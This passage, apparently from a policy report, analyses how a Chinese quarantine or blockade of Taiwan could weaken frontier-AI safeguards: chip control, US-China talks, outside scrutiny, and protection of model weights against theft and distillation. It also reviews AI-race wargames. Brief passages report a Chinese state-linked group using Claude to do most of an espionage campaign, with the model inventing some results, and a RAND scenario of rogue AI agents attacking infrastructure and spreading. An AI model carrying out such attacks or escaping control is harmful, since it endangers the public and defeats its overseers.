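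Research ideas are much harder to contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal them and point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, copied its design. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, much as a country that steals AI research still needs chips.

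The third method is distillation, in which one company asks another's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no break-in. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, says that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies have done this through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is often legitimate, but accuse the companies of disguising their identities and breaking the American companies' terms of use. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain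 Chinese AI models.

### How secure the companies are

RAND's 2024 report also defined five levels of protection, a scale now widely used to describe AI security. Before defining these levels, its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
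|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access controls on sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres; logs of all sensitive access |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Strict control of access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Specialised hardware at every outside connection; four layers |
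| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the precautions for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

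Levels 4 and 5 guard against many of the same hackers, and differ mainly in how much government effort against one target they are meant to withstand. A company at level 4 might therefore be safe from China in an ordinary year but not in a crisis, even if its defences stayed the same.

The two leading American companies do not seem to have reached level 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described state attackers with new methods as "out of scope" for its protections and said that no frontier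 developer could yet keep them out.

Anthropic had set a similar boundary earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy whose security standard covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but covered state programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists security first among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for level 5, appeared only in May 2026.

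Attackers less capable than states have also got past AI companies' security. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the usual blocks on dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals stole customer data in October from Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to thousands of other companies.

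### What spies and hackers have already done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, but Meta had already been sharing them with approved researchers. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the defences are good, because many of the security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. China may also have had little need to steal weights while its companies could copy American models through ordinary accounts.

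Prosecutors have proved the theft of other AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit. Companies don't always report breaches promptly. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' discussions of the company's technology on an internal forum. OpenAI thought the hacker had no connection to a foreign government and did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later.

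Hackers have also begun to use AI for espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. In a September 2026 report on later cases, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI poses a greater danger by making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper than by finding new flaws. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a 4 December report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several American agencies. The affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

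Two other Chinese campaigns show the difference between spying and preparing for sabotage. In late 2024 American officials revealed that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, where it collected call records and listened to some calls. The other group, Volt Typhoon, got into power, water, transport and communications networks that hold little worth stealing. In February 2024 American agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these networks in a major crisis or conflict, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

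China publicly calls Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present understood the remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 it accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. In December 2024 it said that American spies had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology companies, and in October 2025 it accused the NSA of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time. China said that tampering there could have disrupted communications, finance and power. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into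 Huawei's servers. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to expect American hackers in their networks during a crisis.

### What a crisis changes

Fear of exposure restrains spies in peacetime. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, with a trade war under way, American officials said China was breaking its promise. During a blockade the United States would already be imposing sanctions on China, so China would have much less to lose by getting caught. In the first days of a quarantine, however, China might tell its hackers to avoid anything provocative if it still hoped to keep the United States from intervening.

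A chip shortage would make stolen weights more valuable, because a country without enough chips to train a frontier model might still have enough to run one. The US government would probably also block Chinese users from American models more strictly, which would make distillation harder and leave theft as the main alternative.

More attempts would also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to steal a company's model weights has a 5% chance of success. Four attempts in a year would give a 19% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴), and twenty would give a 64% chance. If a government also assigned its best hackers to the job, each attempt would be more likely to succeed.

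Hackers who hold access in reserve would have a reason to use it early, because defenders on high alert might find them and shut them out. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The attack probably targeted the Ukrainian military, but it also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. Sabotage aimed at one American data centre could spread to others that use the same equipment.

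Defenders usually cannot tell what an intruder intends. Suppose that in the second week of a blockade of Taiwan, an AI company finds that Chinese hackers have planted software in the system that manages a data centre's power supply. The hackers may only want to know how much electricity the site uses, which would help them estimate the size of a training run. But the same access might let them shut the site down, and American officials would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the hackers meant to spy or to sabotage.

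Officials might also blame the wrong country for an attack. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into hundreds of American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attack to two California teenagers and a young Israeli. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The same difficulty would help a third country or a criminal gang pass as China, and Beijing would find it harder to prove its innocence.

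### Data centres as wartime targets

Governments at war now have a precedent for attacking data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres. Amazon confirmed that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another struck close to one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

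The attack disrupted about 60 Amazon services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reports that the affected services included banking and payments. Amazon divides its cloud in each region into separate zones so that a fault in one leaves the others running. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates region together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The zones protected customers better against a fire or a broken cable than against an enemy who could choose several targets.

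Military use of AI makes data centres more attractive targets. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American armed forces run the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, though the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. An enemy cannot easily tell which data centres serve the military, and many probably also serve civilian customers such as banks.

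Most American frontier training happens much farther from China than the Gulf sites are from Iran. A Chinese missile attack on Texas or Virginia would risk nuclear war, so Beijing would be more likely to try hacking or covert sabotage. Distance only partly protects against sabotage. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and damaged bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Data centres in Japan would be closer to the fighting, as would those in Malaysia, where many companies rent AI chips. China's own data centres would be within range of American weapons.

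A successful strike would do more lasting damage to hardware than to models. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so a company that lost a site might lose only a few days of work if it kept the copies elsewhere. But it could not replace the chips during a blockade. In the earlier example of a year-long blockade, destroying 5% of the original stock would cancel a third of the year's growth in compute. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the threat of such losses would be a permanent deterrent, but in a war over Taiwan either side might attack data centres to hinder the other's armed forces.

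### How a theft would damage other safeguards

A company can monitor how people use its model, block dangerous requests and ban users who keep making them. It can also withdraw the model if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. None of this works on a stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone could then distribute the altered version widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

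A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep it secret, which limits the danger from criminals. But each copy gives thieves another target, and a wartime agency in a hurry might not protect its copy well. The harm also depends on how far ahead the stolen model is of models anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what led Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos. If they are right, stealing such a model would give attackers a few months' advantage rather than entirely new capabilities.

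Even a lead of a few months over China could matter. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies want to use three of those months for safety tests. If China steals the best American model, the lead disappears at once. The United States might regain it with its next model, because China could not fully learn from the stolen weights how to build a better one. If China also steals the research ideas, the United States might not regain its lead.

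Nobody would know for certain how much of the American companies' lead remained, because a successful theft can go undetected. The companies might keep testing in the mistaken belief that they were still ahead, or abandon the tests because of a theft that never happened. The second mistake seems more likely in a crisis, when officials would hear constant warnings about Chinese spies and could not disprove most of them.

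The same suspicion would make agreements harder to reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few places whose security the other side could verify, as one way to check how a country uses its AI. It warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. Until then, each government would worry that an inspector might be looking for a way to break in. Officials who had just discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into a data centre would be especially reluctant to let Chinese inspectors visit it.

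### Whether a crisis could improve security

A crisis would also bring the companies help they lack in peacetime. Intelligence agencies could tell them which hackers were targeting them and what methods to look for. Ukraine benefited from this kind of help in April 2022, when its specialists, working with Microsoft and the Slovak security company ESET, stopped a Russian attempt to cut power to part of the country. Another RAND report outlines four ways for the American government and the industry to improve AI security together. In one, companies regulate themselves but share intelligence and technical expertise with the government.

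Companies might disconnect an unreleased model within days, since no customers depend on it, and an order to do so would be easy to justify during a war. A model with many millions of users has to stay online, though the government could order the company to withdraw it. Some other protections would take much longer because they require new hardware or differently built data centres. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5. If a crisis began before such an effort had finished, companies would have to improvise.

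Protection against theft is already too weak to stop a determined state, so in that respect a crisis may change it less than any other safeguard. If the government moved quickly, the weights might be safer after three months of blockade than before it. The most dangerous time would be the first few weeks, when Chinese hackers had new orders and the companies had not yet disconnected anything.

Better security could also reduce outside scrutiny. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people or fewer, and outside evaluators would be among the easiest to exclude. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary, and RAND suggested letting people work with a model through restricted systems that make copying difficult. Evaluators could test a model this way, but only if the company and the government had agreed to it.

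Spying can also calm a crisis by showing each side that the other is not about to attack. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a nuclear strike. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war. A Chinese spy at an American AI company might similarly reassure Beijing by reporting that superintelligence was still years away.

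Beijing would have trouble trusting such a report, because the spy could not rule out a secret project elsewhere. The report might also alarm Beijing, for example by revealing that the US government had put most of the country's chips into one training run. Isolating the companies' networks would keep out spies who might have brought reassurance as well as those who came to steal. Chinese leaders would then have to judge American progress from electricity use and satellite pictures of buildings and, if frightened, would probably assume the worst.

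## What wargames combining Taiwan and frontier AI have found

No government has yet had to handle a great-power military crisis and a race to build AGI at the same time. The closest substitute for experience is a wargame in which officials and experts play the decision-makers. Many games cover a war over Taiwan and a growing number cover AI, but hardly any combine the two.

### What a game can show

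Most AI games are tabletop exercises. Players take the roles of leaders and discuss how to respond to a crisis, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. A session usually lasts a few hours, whereas a full-scale military wargame can last a week and take a year to plan.

These exercises are good for finding options that planners have overlooked. They also reveal misunderstandings, since two teams may interpret the same move in opposite ways. A reaction that recurs with different players is worth taking seriously.

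A wargame cannot show how likely anything is. The designers decide that there will be a crisis, so its appearance in the game is no evidence that one will happen. The share of groups that make a certain choice isn't a probability either, since the players are not the real leaders and most games have few runs. Four unanimous runs are weak evidence even about what a fifth group would do, because a reaction with a 47% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

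The people running a game also affect its results. Domino Theory's *War game tests regional security with U.S. and Japan involvement* describes one in which Chinese forces surrounded Taiwan and occupied Pratas, an outlying island. Five retired Taiwanese admirals and generals and two civilian experts played Taiwan's side. The control team disliked their response because the players couldn't explain how they were balancing Taiwan's sovereignty against the risk of escalation, so it asked for another the next day. The first response is better evidence of how Taiwanese commanders might react, though the second may have been better policy.

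### Where Taiwan and AI meet

Most Taiwan wargames leave out frontier AI. The CSIS games on an invasion and a blockade track ships, aircraft and fuel, and their players don't have to decide whether to release a new AI model or whether to keep talking to Beijing about AI.

Some newer Taiwan games include AI, but as an adviser or a weapon. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas gave players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities a new AI tool and asked how best to use it as tension over Taiwan rose. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, is set in a crisis in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block attempts to help it. One committee of people managed the crisis while OpenAI's GPT-4 played a second committee, so that the researchers could compare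 their decisions.

CSIS has concentrated on cyberattacks. In a China-Taiwan exercise it ran in July 2026, members of Congress had to respond to simulated AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which an AI attacker on China's side tried to delay an American mobilisation by disrupting ports. When the American team protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, the attacker adapted. A three-day disruption could be enough to matter, partly because American leaders would spend that time working out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war.

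These games are relevant to how a Taiwan crisis would unfold, but they were built to study how AI is used in a crisis, not whether the safeguards on AI survive one. Other games begin with the race to build AGI and leave players free to act on Taiwan. No published game appears to combine the two subjects by design, starting a Taiwan crisis while companies are close to AGI and recording what happens to the safeguards.

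An unpublished wargame combining Taiwan and frontier AI may exist. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI labs are running Pentagon-style war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. The labs have little reason to publish the results.

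### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running public record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build what its designers call radically transformative AI (roughly AGI). In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to an invasion, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It may keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' moves together, using each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. If a team builds transformative AI, a dice roll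 usually decides whether the system is safe, with better odds for teams that have invested in safety research.

Taiwan came up often but rarely decided the outcome. Teams used little military force before the final stage, and when they did use it, it was usually over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and those actions could end with Chinese troops seizing TSMC's factories. Such seizures set Western companies back significantly, and in some games China got the factories running again and benefited.

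Losing the chips slowed AI development without stopping it, consistent with the earlier arithmetic on installed chips, and made the teams trust each other less. In a typical case, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, American companies' research slowed, and the American government's response made the world less stable even though the fighting did not spread.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was nearly universal in the games and among the players' most common actions. Victims often learned of it only near the end. Since theft was far more common than a move against Taiwan, much of it must have happened without a Taiwan crisis. This supports the view that protection against theft is already weak in peacetime.

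The nearest thing to evidence of a common-cause failure concerns war in general. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the final stage of a game. It destroyed data centres, deprived the teams of skilled researchers and safety research, and gave everyone a strong reason to deploy AI in a hurry, so one event did several kinds of damage at once. But this finding is a general impression from many games, and the paper does not count how often these harms occurred together.

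Two features of the game limit what can be concluded from Taiwan's limited role. The facilitator decides how much research each team loses in a blockade, so the blockade's importance depends on the facilitator's judgment. Each turn also covers two years, so a six-month quarantine would begin and end within a single turn. If talks collapsed in the quarantine's first week and a company dropped its safety limits in the fourth month, the game could not show that the two failures overlapped.

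The game is also better suited to studying a war over AI than one over sovereignty. The players have come to compete over AI, so they see Taiwan as a source of chips. Their moves are weak evidence of how leaders would treat AI safeguards if Beijing attacked for political reasons before either government had given AGI much thought.

### RAND's Day After exercises

In RAND's exercises, players act as a committee of the US National Security Council that has to advise the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Usually 10 to 16 people take part. They hear about the crisis, discuss it, and then learn of a new development that normally makes it worse. The session takes two hours and requires no preparation.

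The format predates the current worry about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise about attacks on computer networks during a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times over five months, and had already used the same method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that the AGI series reached 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, and that its purpose is "not prediction but preparedness".

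Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, comes closest to simulating an AI race between the American and Chinese governments. The players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. According to Predd and colleagues, players often wanted to invest public money in AI and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. Players who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

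Many players who expected the first country with AGI to keep its advantage wanted the government to respond so fast that it would have to bypass its normal procedures. They wanted this even though the exercise included no military crisis. A blockade would presumably add to the pressure.

The Robot Insurgency scenario is more relevant to Taiwan, although it is not about Taiwan either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held in 2025. A cyberattack takes control of vehicles, robots and power and water systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

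In the first week, players in every run asked whether China was behind the attack. If it was, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought the United States could hardly do both, because rushing forces towards the Taiwan Strait would make it very difficult to ask Beijing for close cooperation on anything.

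This is the best published evidence that military confrontation and cooperation on AI hinder each other. The AI disaster comes first here, whereas the order that matters most for a Taiwan crisis is the reverse. But the two responses would probably conflict more if a blockade had already begun, because American forces would already be on the move and officials would have a stronger reason to suspect China.

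Players in all four runs thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing and use it before an emergency. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could become that back channel if the two governments agree on its purpose. The players also expected an AI emergency to create military risks, and they wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

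RAND's biological scenario has less to do with Taiwan. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better monitoring for outbreaks, which would help regardless of what governments decided about AI.

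### What players chose

| | Intelligence Rising | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the rival | Few agreements to slow down, and frequent cheating on them | A split between countering China and seeking an understanding | Cooperation against a rogue AI, confrontation if China was responsible |
| Control of companies | Partnerships in the United States, nationalisation more often in China | Public support for companies, with a framework for working together | Help from companies to analyse AI and shut systems down |
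| Safety | No team delayed its final system over imminent safety fears | Some players would give up part of the American lead | Targeted shutdowns and attacks on the rogue AI |
| Escalation | The side that was behind often attacked the leader | More aggressive advice from believers in a first-mover advantage | A move to pre-empt China if it was responsible |

Players rarely rejected talks on principle, but they tended to start them late. In Intelligence Rising, teams often began negotiating when one side was about to finish its AI system, and the resulting deals were hasty. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and at least one team with significant research capacity usually chose to cheat. The best results came from agreements that players had begun preparing many turns earlier. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety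 and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) similarly found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

In the same exercises, governments depended on what AI companies chose to tell them. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, and they usually kept the final decision to deploy even after partnering with it. The American team hardly ever used the Defense Production Act. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with that law, and the Commerce Department cut off access to two of the company's models. The games may therefore understate how forcefully an American government would treat an AI company, even without a war.

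The most discouraging result is that no team delayed a finished system out of concern about an imminent danger. The facilitators explicitly offered almost every team with a finished system the chance to delay it, and many of the players knew a good deal about AI safety. Teams could pause earlier, and games in which they did often went better. By the last turn, however, a team that waited could lose to a rival that didn't. A Taiwan crisis might put companies in that position sooner.

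RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* helps explain the pattern in theory. It models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country would gain most in the long run from mutual cooperation, but does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage, and both end up with less economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. The model has no human players, so it shows where certain incentives would lead rather than how leaders respond to them.

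Some games have reached the public mainly through fiction. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, China steals the weights of a leading American model, and its leaders later debate whether to move against Taiwan. Readers cannot tell which of these events came from players and which from the writers, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of what players tend to do.

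### Weaknesses of the evidence

The players are mostly Western. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore; most of the rest were online or elsewhere in Europe. Five of the games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Players representing China generally took safety seriously and behaved more predictably than those representing the United States. This may reflect how China would act, or only how British and American players imagine it would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

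RAND's players have more relevant experience, but all of them play the American side. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 places went to current or former government officials and the other 33 to analysts. China appears only in the briefings, so no player can refuse a call, misread an American move or offer a deal on its behalf. An exercise like this can show that American officials would want to talk to Beijing, but not whether the talks would last. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a day-long exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government in 2025, which adds a perspective from outside the United States, though still a Western one.

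The designers' beliefs about AI are built into the rules. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress faster than they expected, to surprise players, and later found that the faster schedule had been closer to the truth. Other assumptions are harder to check. The rules made it harder for American teams than for Chinese teams to nationalise a company, by adding tests that represented opposition in Congress or the courts, so it is unsurprising that nationalisation was more common in China.

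A two-hour exercise is also too short to show many of the failures in a real crisis, which would develop slowly. Players can state a preference in that time, but they will not get tired, lose an election or discover that an order had no effect. Officials might keep a scheduled meeting in the first week and then cancel the next three. If the exercise ended after the first meeting, the talks would look like a success.

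Published results are also a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. RAND's reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 of the hundreds of runs it says it has held. They describe common themes rather than each group's final advice, so readers cannot count how many groups recommended each option. The Intelligence Rising paper relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in a standard form after only 17 of the 43 games. Dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones, which may make theft and last-minute attacks look more common than they were.

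Researchers could run more wargames cheaply by having language models play. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns against basing policy on the results of such games. A model that both plays a leader and judges the outcome decides what the leader tries to do and whether it works, so its bias towards or against escalation could be mistaken for a finding. Matlin thinks these games are useful for finding faults in AI systems that advise decision-makers. They could also help designers spot confusing rules before inviting people to play.

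### A game that would test for common-cause failure

A better test would compare two versions of the same game, with the same AI companies, technical advances and accidents. In one version, China would impose a quarantine on Taiwan in the second turn, for reasons unrelated to AI. The control version would have no military crisis. Official talks and company promises have often failed in peacetime, so only the difference between the two versions would show the effect of the crisis.

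The game should have separate teams for the American and Chinese governments, at least one company in each country, and outside evaluators. If possible, people who have worked in or closely with the Chinese government should play China. Participants in the existing Track 2 dialogues would be obvious candidates. Each turn should cover a month or two rather than two years, and the game should continue for at least a year after the quarantine ends, to see which safeguards return.

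The designers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure.

| Safeguard | Failure |
|---|---|
| Control over chips | Washington can no longer influence others by granting or withholding new chips |
| Talks between the United States and China | No official AI meeting for six months, or a warning of an AI incident goes unanswered |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent testers lose access to a company's most capable model |
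| Domestic restraint | A company breaks or suspends one of its safety limits with the government's approval |
| Protection against theft | Another government obtains the weights of a leading model |

Ideally, the judges would not know which version they were scoring, but someone would first have to remove every mention of Taiwan from the record. Theft needs particular care because a dice roll or a facilitator determines whether an attempt succeeds. If the designers gave hackers better odds during the quarantine, they would be assuming the effect the game is meant to test. The odds should depend only on how many attempts the players make and how much they spend on defence.

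War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, an experimental wargame about deterrence in which players choose an action before they learn of any threats from their opponents. It would similarly help if players in a Taiwan game wrote down what they planned to do about each safeguard just before hearing of the quarantine. Researchers could then see which plans changed and ask why.

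Another version of the game could test whether the quarantine causes both the chip shortage and the collapse of the talks (a common cause), or whether the shortage itself ends the talks (a cascade). In this version, the quarantine would go ahead but an airlift would keep Taiwan's chip exports moving. If the talks still collapse as often as before, the chip shortage was not the cause. If they survive much more often, protecting the chip supply would also help protect the talks.

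The number of runs needed depends on the strength of the effect. In the report's earlier illustration, a crisis raised each safeguard's chance of failure from about 3% to 70%. Three or more of the five safeguards would fail in about 84% of games with a crisis and almost none without one, so five runs of each version would probably be enough to reveal the difference. If the crisis raised the chance only to 30%, three or more would fail in about 16% of the crisis games, and the designers would need at least 50 runs of each version. That is a large project, but RAND held 52 of its shorter exercises in about a year.

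## Whether the failures would come together

Until somebody runs a game like that, judging whether the safeguards would fail together means comparing how much pressure each can take. The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard would hold up at each of the five stages of a Taiwan crisis, using the definitions of failure proposed for the game.

| Stage | Control over chips | Talks | Outside scrutiny | Domestic restraint | Protection against theft |
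|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drill | Unlikely: fabs keep running | Possible: Beijing cancels a round | Unlikely: no reason for new secrecy | Unlikely: little public alarm | Possible: already weak against states |
| Quarantine | Possible: depends on gas deliveries | Likely: suspension is a cheap signal | Possible: private orders limit access | Possible: deadlines slip unnoticed | Possible: more attempts |
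| Blockade | Likely: gas runs out in days | Likely: sanctions end trade talks too | Possible: officials classify new models | Possible: nobody enforces the rules | Likely: China has little left to lose |
| Missile strikes or island seizure | Possible: fabs survive a short fight | Likely: neither side wants to be seen talking | Possible: depends on American involvement | Possible: depends on American involvement | Likely: hackers use their access early |
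| Invasion | Likely: fabs close or burn | Likely: the two may be at war | Likely: a secret national project | Likely: military contracts override rules | Possible: weeks of warning to lock weights away |

Talks fail first, and scrutiny and domestic restraint probably survive anything short of a major war. No stage makes all five failures likely. Only one failure is marked "likely" in the quarantine row, which matters because CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* describes a quarantine as more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion.

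Milder pressure on Taiwan has not stopped the AI talks between the US and China. AsiaOne's *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol* (2026) says China has stepped up its activity off Taiwan's east coast since June, and gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) reports a complaint by Taiwan's coast guard about one of the patrols. Trump and Xi agreed on their AI dialogue during the same months.

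### A 60-day quarantine

CSIS has published two quarantine scenarios, one lasting about a week and the other a little over two. Suppose instead that a quarantine lasts 60 days, because Taipei tells shipping companies to ignore China's rules and some do, and that it ends without fighting. The events below are invented, but most have a precedent.

As in the CSIS scenarios, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" and gives ships 48 hours to comply. On day 1 the Chinese coast guard starts boarding ships that have not filed the right declarations. It leaves American and Japanese vessels alone, which CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* suggests could help keep both countries out. The US Navy watches. In a CSIS survey of experts, only 13% of the Americans and 9% of the Taiwanese were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against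 a quarantine.

On day 3 Trump approves the arms package he has been holding back, and Beijing suspends the AI dialogue.

By day 5, half of the tankers that bring Taiwan's natural gas are staying away. The island's stocks would last 11 days with no deliveries, so they last 22 days with half the usual amount. Focus Taiwan's *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill* (2026) reports that in June President Lai Ching-te ordered better communication with commercial shipping after a tabletop exercise on a Chinese quarantine. But when the stocks run out on day 27, the island still loses about a quarter of its electricity, because gas generates half of it, and TSMC starts work on fewer wafers. The analysts Singleton and Montgomery, quoted by Fox News, fear a worse case, in which power falls by half within weeks and leaders must choose between hospitals and chipmakers.

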